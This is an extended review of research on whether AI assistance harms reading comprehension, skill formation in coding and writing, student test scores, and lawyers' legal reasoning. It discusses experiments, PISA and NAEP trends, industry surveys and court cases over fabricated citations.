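The students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. They worked for no less time overall, so here AI led to more reading. The shift was only about a minute and a half per student, which seems too little to produce the whole gain. Students most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, and those explanations probably contributed more to it.

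Contractor and Reyes also sorted AI users by their chat logs. About half used AI for "augmentation", mostly to have things explained, and about a third for "automation", mostly to have the essay written. The table gives each group's lead over students without AI, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Explanation users | Essay-writing users |
|---|---|---|
| First essay, AI available | 0.05 | 0.54 |
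| First test, no AI | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Second essay, no AI | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Second test, no AI | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better first essays, but that advantage was gone a week later. This fits the contrast between giving students answers and giving them hints. However, students again chose how to use the tool, the groups were small, and none of the four leads after a week was statistically significant. Even the students who had ChatGPT write for them did not end up behind those who had no AI.

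The results are also weak evidence against the idea that using AI makes people worse at judging their own ability. After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked students how many questions they thought they had got right. Both groups underestimated their scores, guessing about 37% when the real average was 51%.

These results are limited as evidence about reading for two reasons. The second test covered the topic the students had already studied, so it measured memory and understanding, not interpretive skill. Students in the lab also had little reason to hurry, because anyone who finished early had to wait until 50 minutes had passed. Contractor and Reyes point out that many students use AI in ordinary coursework to save time. A student who learns more per minute but stops sooner may learn less overall.

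### Reading code and finding what is wrong with it

Programmers also read closely, since a misplaced "else" can change a program as much as a misplaced "or" changes a statute. Code is useful to researchers because an answer about it is usually right or wrong.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python that none of them had used. The developers had 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Then, without AI, everyone took a 14-question quiz on reading code, finding errors in it and understanding the library's concepts.

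The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz and the other group 67%, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect size was 0.74. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

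The gap was largest on debugging and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had expected this, since both groups read plenty of code during the tasks, but the group without AI had more errors to fix. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that people will catch AI's mistakes, because a checker needs to notice where a text has gone wrong more than to follow what it says. The breakdown was exploratory, though, and rests on a few questions of each type.

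Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What developers did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
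| Began with questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The developers in the top two rows got complete answers from the AI and still scored as well as people who had no AI, apparently because they then made sure they understood the answers. This complicates the advice to ask for hints, but with five people in the two rows, the evidence is suggestive at best. In the bottom row, confusion could easily have caused the reliance on AI, since developers who were already lost would take longest, keep asking the AI to fix things and then fail the quiz. Anthropic's summary does not claim that the patterns caused the scores.

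Shen and Tamkin were teaching people something new, so their result is about failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one. In their pilot studies on one recruitment platform, 35% of people in the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Liu and colleagues also had to ask online participants not to use AI in the final questions. If some did, the true gap in reading scores could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

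A smaller experiment tested whether people can find errors in work they have just produced. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, and in a third the participants had never seen, and asked them to find the errors without AI. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code.

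People who had used AI knew the resulting code better than a stranger's code but less well than code they had written alone. Memory explains a good part of the difference. People said they had spotted 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the AI-assisted code. Using AI saved about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search for errors. These programs were single functions, and the trade-off would probably be worse with larger programs, where nobody can reread everything.

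### Essays written with ChatGPT and then without it

The best-known study in this area offers weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people with electrodes as they wrote essays over three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. In a fourth session, 18 of them switched conditions. Former ChatGPT users wrote alone, and people who had written alone used ChatGPT. The researchers reported weaker connections between brain regions in the former ChatGPT users than in people who had practised writing unaided. ChatGPT users had also struggled to quote from essays they had just finished.

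In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the original study needed about 159 participants. They also found that two passages of the original paper give opposite results for quoting in the fourth session, and point out that weaker brain connectivity need not mean less thinking. Teachers gave high scores to the essays that former ChatGPT users wrote alone. The study is about writing, so it adds very little to the evidence on reading.

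### What could explain the conflicting results

The main experiments line up as follows. A minus sign means that people who had practised with AI did worse without it.

| Experiment | What the AI could do in practice | Test without AI | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Answer the question | New texts, at once | −0.42 |
| Liu and colleagues, second fraction experiment | Solve the problem | Similar problems, at once | −0.20 |
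| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Solve the problem | Later maths exam | −0.19 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Write the code | Quiz on the same library, at once | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explain the topic, draft the essay | New questions on the same topic, a week later | +0.27 |

The kind of help is the best-supported explanation, because Bastani and colleagues assigned it at random. Contractor and Reyes see the same pattern when they combine their own results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average gain from AI was 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from experiments where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from those where it worked as a coach.

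A related possibility is that people learn less from whichever stage of the task the AI takes over. In the reading experiment, GPT-5 could do exactly what the test would later require. With AI, the developers ran into fewer errors, and they did worst at debugging. The Middlebury students did less of the drafting but still did the reading, and the tests were mostly about what they had read. On this view, a lawyer who reads a case and has AI draft the memo is in a much better position than one who drafts the memo alone after having AI read the case. But the Middlebury students also wrote slightly better essays a week later, after doing less of the drafting, which doesn't fit this view. Perhaps they learned from seeing a good draft, as some of the poetry readers may have learned from the AI's interpretations.

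The studies also offered different incentives. Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers, with $100 for each winning ticket, and proctors watched them work. Liu and colleagues' participants got no reward for correct answers, and Shen and Tamkin paid developers a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. Stronger incentives would probably have reduced the skipping, but they seem less likely to have taught the developers to debug code they had never had to fix.

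A longer delay before the test could shrink the measured harm or increase it. If people skip questions because they are annoyed at losing the AI, the effect should be gone by the next morning. If easy practice leaves weaker memories, the harm should show up more clearly after a week. Contractor and Reyes cite two other experiments with delayed tests, one on cover letters after 24 hours and one on modifying code after a week, and both found gains of 0.41 standard deviations. But Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework retained less, so a delay doesn't reliably favour AI.

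*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of the wider literature, found no significant difference in AI's effects by type of learning task, length of use or version of the model. This is a reason to be cautious about neat explanations, including the ones above. It doesn't refute them, because the studies differ in many ways at once, and length of use is not the same as the delay before a test.

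Length of use may be the more serious gap. The fear is about people who habitually delegate their reading, but Liu and colleagues' readers had GPT-5 for only five questions, and 13 minutes is too short for anyone to lose the ability to read. Bastani and colleagues' pupils had the most practice with AI of anyone in the table, at four sessions, but they were doing maths. The harm could be much larger than these experiments found if the reluctance to try builds up with daily use, or close to nothing if people adjust to working without AI after a few questions.

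## Whether students' reading ability is falling, and how much AI explains

Teenagers' reading scores peaked around 2012, ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI can't have started the decline. AI may still have made it worse. In the largest international test, scores have fallen faster since 2022 than before.

### The test results

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) test to 15-year-olds every three or four years. According to *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the average reading score across OECD countries was 461 in 2025, the lowest so far. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports a fall of 28 points since 2015. The OECD counts 20 points as about a year of schooling.

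Subtracting the OECD's totals for different periods gives a fall in reading scores of about 3 points from 2015 to 2018, 11 from 2018 to 2022 and 14 from 2022 to 2025. The average yearly fall therefore grew from roughly one point to three, then five.

The main US tests are the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which uses a different scale, so its points don't compare with PISA's.

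| Test | Latest reading result | Earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, age 15, OECD average | Down 14 points, 2022 to 2025 | Falling since about 2012 |
| NAEP, grades 4 and 8 | Down 2 points, 2022 to 2024 | Down 3 points, 2019 to 2022 |
| NAEP, grade 12 | Down 3 points, 2019 to 2024 | Down 7 points, 1992 to 2019 |
| NAEP long-term trend, age 9 | Up in 2024–25 | Years of decline |
| NAEP long-term trend, age 13 | No similar gain in 2024–25 | Years of decline |

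The grade 12 figures come from *Explore Results for the 2024 NAEP Reading Assessment at Grade 12*, published by NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs the tests. The figures for the younger grades come from K-12 Dive. Chalkbeat's *NAEP scores for class of 2024 show major declines* (2025) reports that the twelfth-graders took the test in early 2024, when chatbots had been available to them for little more than a year. Most of the ten-point drop in grade 12 scores since 1992 happened before chatbots were available. The gap between strong and weak students has also been widening since around 2010, according to the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for the tests.

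*After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that nine-year-olds improved in the newest US results. These children were too young to be in school when the pandemic closed classrooms. They also probably use phones and chatbots less than 13-year-olds do, so several explanations fit the difference between the two ages' results equally well.

Adults' reading has declined too. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested people aged 16 to 65 in 2022 and 2023, and literacy had improved over the previous decade only in Denmark and Finland. In the United States, the share of adults at or below the lowest of the survey's main literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, when chatbots were still new.

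Voluntary reading has been declining for even longer. The share of 15-year-olds who told PISA that they read only if they have to rose between 2009 and 2018. *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years of the American Time Use Survey* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of Americans who read for pleasure on a given day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023.

### Less able or less willing

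PISA results don't affect students' grades, and students said they tried less hard in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. Lower effort may therefore explain part of the fall in scores.

The reading test opens with simple statements that students have to judge quickly. The share of students who answered these fast and wrongly rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. Fast, wrong answers also became more common in the rest of the test, while more students reached the last questions. Scores dropped more in the later parts of the test than in the earlier ones. This looks like students rushing to finish. It resembles the skipping that Liu and colleagues saw after they took GPT-5 away, but comparing 2018 with 2025 can't show whether the rushing began before or after chatbots.

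Effort probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Between 2018 and 2022, students' success rates fell most on questions that asked them to evaluate a text or combine several pieces of information, and least on questions that asked them to find a single fact. Students had particular trouble with long texts. The harder questions most resemble close reading, and students were getting worse at them before they had chatbots.

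### The older causes

The length of pandemic school closures doesn't predict how countries' reading scores changed. Sweden did not close its schools in the spring of 2020, and its reading scores later dropped by about 21 points. Colombia closed its schools for around 20 weeks, and its scores dropped by 9 points. Costa Rica closed its schools for about as long as Colombia and saw no significant change. The pandemic may have done more harm through habits that outlasted it, such as missing school. Across OECD countries, the share of fourth-graders absent at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

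The timing of the decline is consistent with phones being a cause, since reading scores peaked just as teenagers were getting smartphones. Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century due to surge in screen time* (2026) reports that students in OECD countries now spend 3.4 hours per weekday on devices for leisure. Phones explain the faster fall since 2022 less well, because total time on devices has gone down slightly since then, although more students spend over an hour a day on social networks or games. Countries that expanded school phone bans between 2022 and 2025 did not see better reading trends than others.

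Many of the children who took PIRLS, an international reading test for ages 9 and 10, in 2016 were old enough to take PISA in 2022. The OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026) compares the two tests and concludes that most of the falls in PISA reading had already appeared in PIRLS. This suggests causes at home, in early reading lessons and in primary schools. The comparison is better evidence about the fall up to 2022 than about the three years after.

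Older students may also get less practice with long texts. In 2018, students who read longer texts for school scored higher in PISA, even after the OECD adjusted for family background. For *The Elite College Students Who Can't Read Books* (2024), Horowitch interviewed 33 professors, most of whom had seen students struggle with the reading. One first-year student at Columbia told a professor in autumn 2022 that her high school had never required her to read an entire book. Professors may remember earlier students as better readers than they were, and selective colleges are not typical, but this student finished high school before ChatGPT was released.

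### Has AI made the decline steeper?

The best circumstantial evidence that AI has contributed to the decline is that reading scores fell most among advantaged students, who use AI for schoolwork more often. Between 2022 and 2025, their scores dropped by 20 points, while those of disadvantaged students dropped by 4. The gap between the two groups narrowed by only 11 points from 2018 to 2025, so it must have widened a little between 2018 and 2022, before chatbots arrived.

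But PISA tests different students each time, so it can't show whether the heavy AI users were the ones whose reading got worse. Other changes could have affected better-off families more. For example, the OECD mentions parents' flexible teleworking as a possible reason for absences, and teleworking is probably more common among professionals. *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (Sawchuk, 2026) also reports that students in the United Kingdom read as well in 2025 as they had three years earlier, which an explanation based on AI has to account for.

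How much AI explains also depends on how often students use it in place of reading. In PISA 2025, 46% of students in OECD countries said they used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, and only 14% said they never used them for any of the four kinds of schoolwork on the questionnaire. Summarising an assigned text was the least common of the four. In 20 countries and economies, most students said they did this no more than once or twice a year.

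Students spent about ten minutes less a day on homework in 2025 than in 2022. Teachers may be assigning less, or students may be using chatbots to finish the same amount faster, and these would have quite different effects on their reading practice.

### Why the 20-point gap is misleading

In another PISA result, the one newspapers covered most, students who used AI to summarise texts, research topics or draft assignments scored about 20 points lower in science than students who did not. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) gives scores of 509 for students who never or almost never used AI to draft assignments and 481 for those who did so daily or almost daily.

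As the OECD points out, weak students may turn to AI when they find the work hard, which could produce this gap. Family background doesn't explain the gap well, because students who don't use AI tend to be poorer, which should lower their scores.

Almost no students used a chatbot in 2022. If using AI in these ways lowered a student's science score by 20 points, and half of students used it that way, the average science score should have fallen by about 10 points by 2025. It did not change. Something else could have raised scores by the same amount, but it seems more likely that most of the gap reflects differences between the students who use AI this way and those who don't.

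Scores also don't fall steadily as AI use rises. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that students who had AI summarise texts between once a month and twice a week outscored both those who did so almost daily and those who did so twice a year or less. Damage from AI summaries can't explain why the least frequent users scored lower than moderate users. In Thailand and Macao, students who drafted with AI at least weekly scored more than 20 points higher than their classmates.

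The 20-point gap is poor evidence about whether AI harms reading, because the OECD compared AI use with science scores, not reading scores.

### Surveys of AI use and critical thinking

In *AI Tools in Society*, a well-known study of adults, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the UK and found a strong negative correlation (−0.68, on a scale from −1 to 1) between their use of AI tools and their critical-thinking scores. Gerlich suggests that people offload their thinking to AI and so practise it less. But people who dislike hard thinking may instead be keener on AI. Age may also contribute, because the younger participants used AI more and scored lower.

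*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using AI at work. Workers who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking on the task, and workers with more confidence in themselves reported more. People may sensibly think less about a task when the AI is good at it, and the survey did not test whether they could still do the task alone.

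Smaller studies look more directly at reading. One followed 15 undergraduates for eight weeks as they read with AI. That is long enough to watch habits form, but the group is too small to show how common a habit is or to detect any but a very large change in skill. A survey of 51 literature students in Pakistan records what they think AI does to their reading. Students can be wrong about this, as were the English pupils who preferred the chatbot but remembered more from their notes.

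### What schools know about cause and effect

Good causal evidence from schools is scarce. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in a Stanford review, about 3%, could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, which matches the experiments on hints and answers, but neither use helped consistently. The review covers learning in general, so it can't show how much of the fall in reading is due to AI.

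School districts have had to set AI policy without knowing how much AI affects students' reading. In September 2026, the two largest districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, September 2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

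### A study that could separate AI from the older decline

Researchers would need to randomise whole schools, because classmates share tools and answers. For a year, one group of schools would set reading homework with a chatbot that summarises and interprets the text. A second group would use a chatbot that only asks questions about it, and a third would do the same reading in supervised sessions without AI. Every student would take an unaided test on unfamiliar texts at the start and the end. For each kind of chatbot:

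effect of AI = (change in schools with the chatbot) − (change in schools without AI)

Phones, absences and the after-effects of the pandemic affect all the schools, so on average they don't change the difference between the groups. If scores fell by 6 points in the schools that used the chatbot for summarising and by 4 in the schools without AI, the chatbot would account for 2 points of the 6-point fall and the older causes for the other 4.

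Paying a random half of the students for correct answers in the final test would help separate skill from effort. If the gap between the schools disappeared among paid students, AI would have made students less willing to read carefully, but not less able to. Another test some months later would show whether any loss lasts.

The study would have to be big. PISA scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100 points, so if AI caused half of the 14-point fall since 2022, its average effect would be about 0.07 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need around 3,200 students in each group even if they could randomise students individually, and probably more if they randomised whole schools.

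The new bans offer a cheaper but weaker test. New York's covers students only through middle school, so researchers could compare reading trends among eighth-graders and ninth-graders before and after the ban. Districts without a ban would show whether the gap between the two grades was changing anyway. Researchers would also need to find out what students do at home, because if eighth-graders use a chatbot after school, the ban might not change their scores even if AI is harming their reading.

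## Whether AI weakens lawyers' reading of cases and statutes

Some law schools have also restricted AI, mostly for beginners. The University of Chicago Law School's *Rethinking Legal Education in the AI Era* (2026) bars first-year students from using laptops, tablets or phones in their core classes, with a few exceptions, and requires them to take exams without internet access. The school believes first-years need to struggle with the material themselves and are less able to judge an AI's answers than they will be later. It allows students to ask a chatbot to clarify a background concept before class. It also teaches AI in the first-year research and writing course, since many students will have to use it in their summer jobs.

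### How lawyers learn to read

American law students learn to read mainly from judgments. They read a case before class, and the professor asks one of them for the facts, the question before the court, the decision and the reasons for it. Then the professor changes the facts. In a class on the Maine overtime case, the professor might ask what would have happened if the drivers had also packed the milk crates. They would probably have lost, because packing for distribution was exempt on either reading. A student who knew only that the drivers won because of a missing comma could not answer. This is called the Socratic method, and Chicago is keeping it.

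Lawyers then get years of practice at work. Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work* describes interviews that the consultancy Positive Group and its research partners held with 16 leaders of large commercial firms. Juniors at these firms traditionally learned through research, document review (searching large numbers of documents for those that matter in a dispute) and due diligence (checking a company's contracts and liabilities before a client buys it). AI now does much of this work. One leader said there was "less requirement to go and interrogate sources".

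How much close reading this work ever taught is uncertain. Someone who has checked 200 leases for a termination clause has mostly practised finding clauses, which is easier than interpreting them, but they are also more likely to notice an unusual one. Firms' leaders disagree too, and some expect juniors to develop faster if AI explains the documents to them. The interviewers did not test anyone's reading, so the leaders' accounts can't establish how much skill juniors are losing.

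The share of law firm attorneys who use AI at least three times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, according to Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026). Summarising documents was one of the four most common uses.

### The Minnesota experiment

Until 2026 there was almost no direct evidence on whether AI undermines lawyers' own reasoning. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, who teach law at the University of Minnesota, then published a randomised experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026). In autumn 2025 they gave about 100 second- and third-year law students four tasks in a row, in a session of around three hours. Students earned more if they did well.

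All four tasks concerned servitudes on personal property, a topic few law students know. A servitude is a restriction or right that binds later owners of a thing as well as the first. Servitudes on land, such as a neighbour's right of way, are common. A servitude on personal property might require anyone who buys a used machine to get spare parts from its original manufacturer.

Each student played a junior lawyer whose boss wanted a memo of about 750 words on the legal rule. The boss supplied five sources totalling 12 pages and just under 5,000 words. The instructions required students to work out how the elements of the rule and its exceptions fitted together, not just summarise each source. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, quotes these instructions. A randomly chosen half of the students used Google's Gemini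 2.5 Pro for this memo, and the other half worked without AI.

| Task | Time limit | Who had AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis: write a memo on the rule in the five sources | 75 minutes | AI group only | AI group's memos 50–70% better |
| Comprehension: six multiple-choice questions, closed book | 10 minutes | Nobody | Averages of 3.86 and 3.88 correct |
| Application: write a memo applying the rule to a client's situation | 60 minutes | Nobody | AI group did better |
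| Revision: improve the application memo | 20 minutes | Everyone | Weak memos improved, strong memos got worse |

Before the experiment began, the researchers registered a prediction that the AI group would write better synthesis memos but do worse on the application task, because these students would not have absorbed the sources. Schwarcz said in the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that they had designed the experiment to test this.

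As predicted, the AI group wrote much better synthesis memos. The average student with AI ranked at the 71st percentile for quality, compared with the 25th for the average student without it. The AI group also took less time, about 61 minutes rather than 69. But contrary to the prediction, students who had used AI for the synthesis later wrote better application memos too, when neither group had AI.

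### Better understanding or better notes

Bednar and colleagues think AI helped students understand the law better, and that the students carried this understanding into the application task. They found that the AI group's advantage on that task vanished when they controlled for the quality of students' synthesis memos. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz says that using AI well can "make you a better lawyer".

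The multiple-choice results don't support this explanation. Students who understood the law better should have answered more questions correctly, but the two groups' averages were only 0.02 of a question apart. However, a test with only six questions could miss a modest difference.

A simpler explanation is that the AI group had better memos to work from. According to Midwest Frontier AI's account of the design, students could consult their own synthesis memos during the application task but not during the multiple-choice questions. The AI group no longer had the chatbot, but it still had memos written with the chatbot's help, which were usually better than the other group's. This would explain why the AI group did better only when students had their memos, and why the advantage disappeared among students whose memos were equally good.

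Controlling for memo quality can't prove either explanation, because the researchers did not randomise memo quality. A student who wrote an excellent memo without AI was probably abler than one who needed AI to write an equally good one. Comparing equally good memos therefore compares abler students without AI to less able students with it, which could hide a benefit of AI that does not depend on memo quality.

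A follow-up could separate the effect of understanding from the effect of notes by taking the memos away before the application task. Or it could give some students in the no-AI group a memo that an AI user had written. If they then did as well as the AI users, good notes would be enough to explain the result.

The difference hardly matters at a desk, where lawyers have their notes, but it matters more in front of a judge. Schwarcz suggests that juniors who learn the law with AI could also do better in oral argument, client meetings and talks with partners. But AI made no difference to results on the closed-book questions, the part of the experiment most like answering without notes in those settings.

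Even if the less flattering explanation is right, the experiment is good evidence against one common fear, because students who used AI for their first pass through the sources could still reason about the law without it.

### Objections to the experiment

In the comments on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a reader objected that students could not properly absorb the sources and write a memo in 75 minutes. If so, the experiment compared AI-assisted reading with a rushed skim. One of the researchers replied that the team had tested the time limit in advance, and that participants in the no-AI group seemed to have enough time because they took 69.46 minutes on average.

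Students averaged more than 69 of the 75 minutes allowed, so many of them must have been working close to the limit. This suggests more strongly that they used the time than that they had enough of it. Even so, most adults could read 5,000 words once in 20 to 25 minutes, which would leave about 50 minutes for rereading and writing. The researchers could not tell how students divided their time between reading and writing. They wanted some time pressure because lawyers work under it. The result therefore probably applies better to a junior lawyer with a memo due that afternoon than to someone with a week to study the same sources.

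A more serious limit of the experiment is that the AI group was also supposed to read the sources. The researchers told these students to upload the five sources, ask Gemini for a synthesis, read the sources, check the synthesis against them and ask follow-up questions. So the experiment compared reading alone with reading plus AI, and earlier experiments of that kind also found little harm. The experiment did not test what happens when a lawyer reads only the AI's memo. Schwarcz says many people skip the checking.

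The researchers also divided the project into small steps, whereas a partner would normally ask for advice on a problem and leave the junior to work out the steps. Schwarcz thinks the division helped because it let students form their own understanding of the law before applying it. A lawyer who pasted in the client's facts and asked for a finished memo would skip that stage.

All the students had done at least a year of case analysis, so they already knew how to question a legal text. Schwarcz argues that this skill makes lawyers good at questioning a chatbot. The experiment can't show whether students who rely on AI from their first week would ever learn that skill. Schwarcz still bans AI in first-year classes, but admits to having no data to justify the ban. Chicago's pilot won't provide that data by itself, because its rules apply to every first-year section, leaving no comparison group.

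The experiment also didn't measure interpretive skill itself, because the application task used new facts but the same law. Three hours is too short to show the effects of using AI on every case for ten years. Schwarcz calls this long-term effect the biggest risk and says nobody has data on it.

### When AI made good memos worse

In the last task, everyone had 20 minutes to improve their application memos with Gemini. The weakest memos gained nearly two points on average, but the strongest lost as many as eight. The researchers had expected all the memos to improve.

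Schwarcz's explanation is that students were tired and short of time, and deferred too much to the AI, which repeated points and made small wording changes that blurred the meaning. The students did not notice because they already knew what they had meant to say. Small changes can matter a great deal in law; one added comma would have decided the Maine overtime case.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because it had no comparison group that revised without AI. Tired students might have made good memos worse even without AI, and regression to the mean could also account for part of the pattern, as in the ACT experiment.

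If Schwarcz is right, the students who lost points could write a precise memo but did not use that skill to check the AI's version. A supervisor who saw only the revised memo might wrongly conclude that the student could not reason precisely.

### What earlier legal trials measured

Schwarcz and various colleagues had already run several trials in which law students used AI. All of the trials measured the quality of the students' work while they still had the AI, so they are evidence about productivity, not lost skill.

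In the first study, GPT-4 helped students on multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays (Choi and Schwarcz, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, 2023). Duncan reports in *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI* that the 48 students sat one exam without AI and a second with it. Scores rose by 29% on average and by 45% among weaker students, but fell by 20% among the best. Here too, the gap between students may have narrowed partly because luck evened out between the two exams.

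In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and not consistently.

Newer tools improved quality too. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons in steps before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that bases its answers on sources it looks up. Productivity rose in five of six tasks, by 50% to 130% where the gain was statistically significant. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan Law School's magazine, students with Vincent included about as many invented facts or sources as students without AI, and fewer than students with o1-preview. Schwarcz says these tools helped strong students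 as well as weak ones. The loss of quality among the best students in the GPT-4 exam may therefore have come from a weak model, while the damage to good memos in the 2026 experiment seems to have come more from hurried revision.

These results make it harder to justify telling lawyers to stop using AI to protect their skills. A firm that refused to use it would give up large gains in speed and quality to avoid a loss of skill that nobody has measured.

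*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes one other trial, which looked at reading itself. In it, 206 law students read complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, to find particular passages and judge the quality of the complaint. Some students had a one-sentence AI summary, some had AI highlighting, some had both and some had neither. Highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measurable loss in the quality of their work. The summary made no difference to speed or quality, and students who had both were slower than those with highlighting alone.

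Highlighting directs readers to the complaint's own words, which may be why it helped with a task that required finding passages. It also makes readers less likely to look at text the AI did not highlight, though that evidently didn't hurt them in this study. Two of the researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, and the tool they tested was already in commercial use. The researchers did not test the students afterwards without the tool.

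### What lawyers believe

The legal publisher LexisNexis surveyed 873 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland in December 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *The mentorship gap*, found that 72% were concerned that juniors who use AI will struggle to develop legal reasoning and argumentation, and 69% were worried about juniors' ability to verify and check sources. According to the report's summary, "Only 2% of lawyers believe AI strengthens their learning."

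The LexisNexis summary leaves a word out of that last figure. Further down, LexisNexis says that 2% thought AI *mainly* strengthens learning. Someone who thinks AI teaches juniors some things and stops them learning others could reasonably reject that statement, so the other 98% need not believe that AI does no good. Legal Futures' *Lawyers worried about impact of AI on training next generation* also omits "mainly", so someone who read only that article or the summary would get the finding wrong.

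LexisNexis also sells an AI product, Lexis+ AI, whose answers link to legal sources. Its report recommends that juniors treat AI as a "thinking partner" and promotes Lexis+ AI as a way to do so. The company benefits if lawyers worry about careless use of AI, but not so much that they stop buying it. This could have influenced which questions the company asked and which answers it put first, though it doesn't mean that the figures are false.

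Bloomberg Law, which also sells legal research tools, concludes in *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) that AI is "not eroding skills", based on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. Lawyers' survey answers can't establish that, because people have to try to use a skill to notice that it has faded, and lawyers who have AI available all day rarely find out how well they read without it.

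The two surveys may be compatible, since LexisNexis asked lawyers about juniors who are still learning, while Bloomberg Law surveyed people who already practise. Both could be right if AI does little harm to lawyers who trained before it and more to those training now. But lawyers have long tended to think the next generation is worse prepared, and neither company tested anyone's reading.

The Minnesota experiment is a reason to distrust expert opinion here. Four law professors who had studied the question closely made a specific prediction about their own students, and the opposite happened. Surveyed lawyers are unlikely to have better grounds for their predictions about juniors over a whole career.

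ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows* reports that 76% of attorneys expect law graduates to be able to cite-check AI-generated material, which means confirming that its references are real and accurate. Only 14% expect them to be skilled at writing prompts. Attorneys therefore want new lawyers to be good at checking while AI is taking over some of the work that used to teach them what to check for.

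### Fabricated citations in court

A fabricated citation is a reference to a case, paper or quotation that does not exist. Courts have found them in a growing number of filings since ChatGPT appeared. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with AI-fabricated material, and by late 2025 it held more than 500.

A count like this doesn't measure how common the problem is, because it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and isn't divided by the enormous number of filings that lawyers make with AI. The total also rises when more lawyers use AI, when people without lawyers use it to write their own filings, and when judges get better at finding fabrications, none of which would mean that lawyers had become worse readers.

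The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injured knee. One of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them $5,000 and described the legal analysis in one of the invented opinions as "gibberish".

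Experience has not kept lawyers out of trouble over their use of AI. Midwest Frontier AI lists a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with a 30-year career who reportedly used AI to "catch up" on a filing in 2026 and resigned over it. A Colorado attorney who blamed an intern for a similar problem in 2023 was temporarily suspended.

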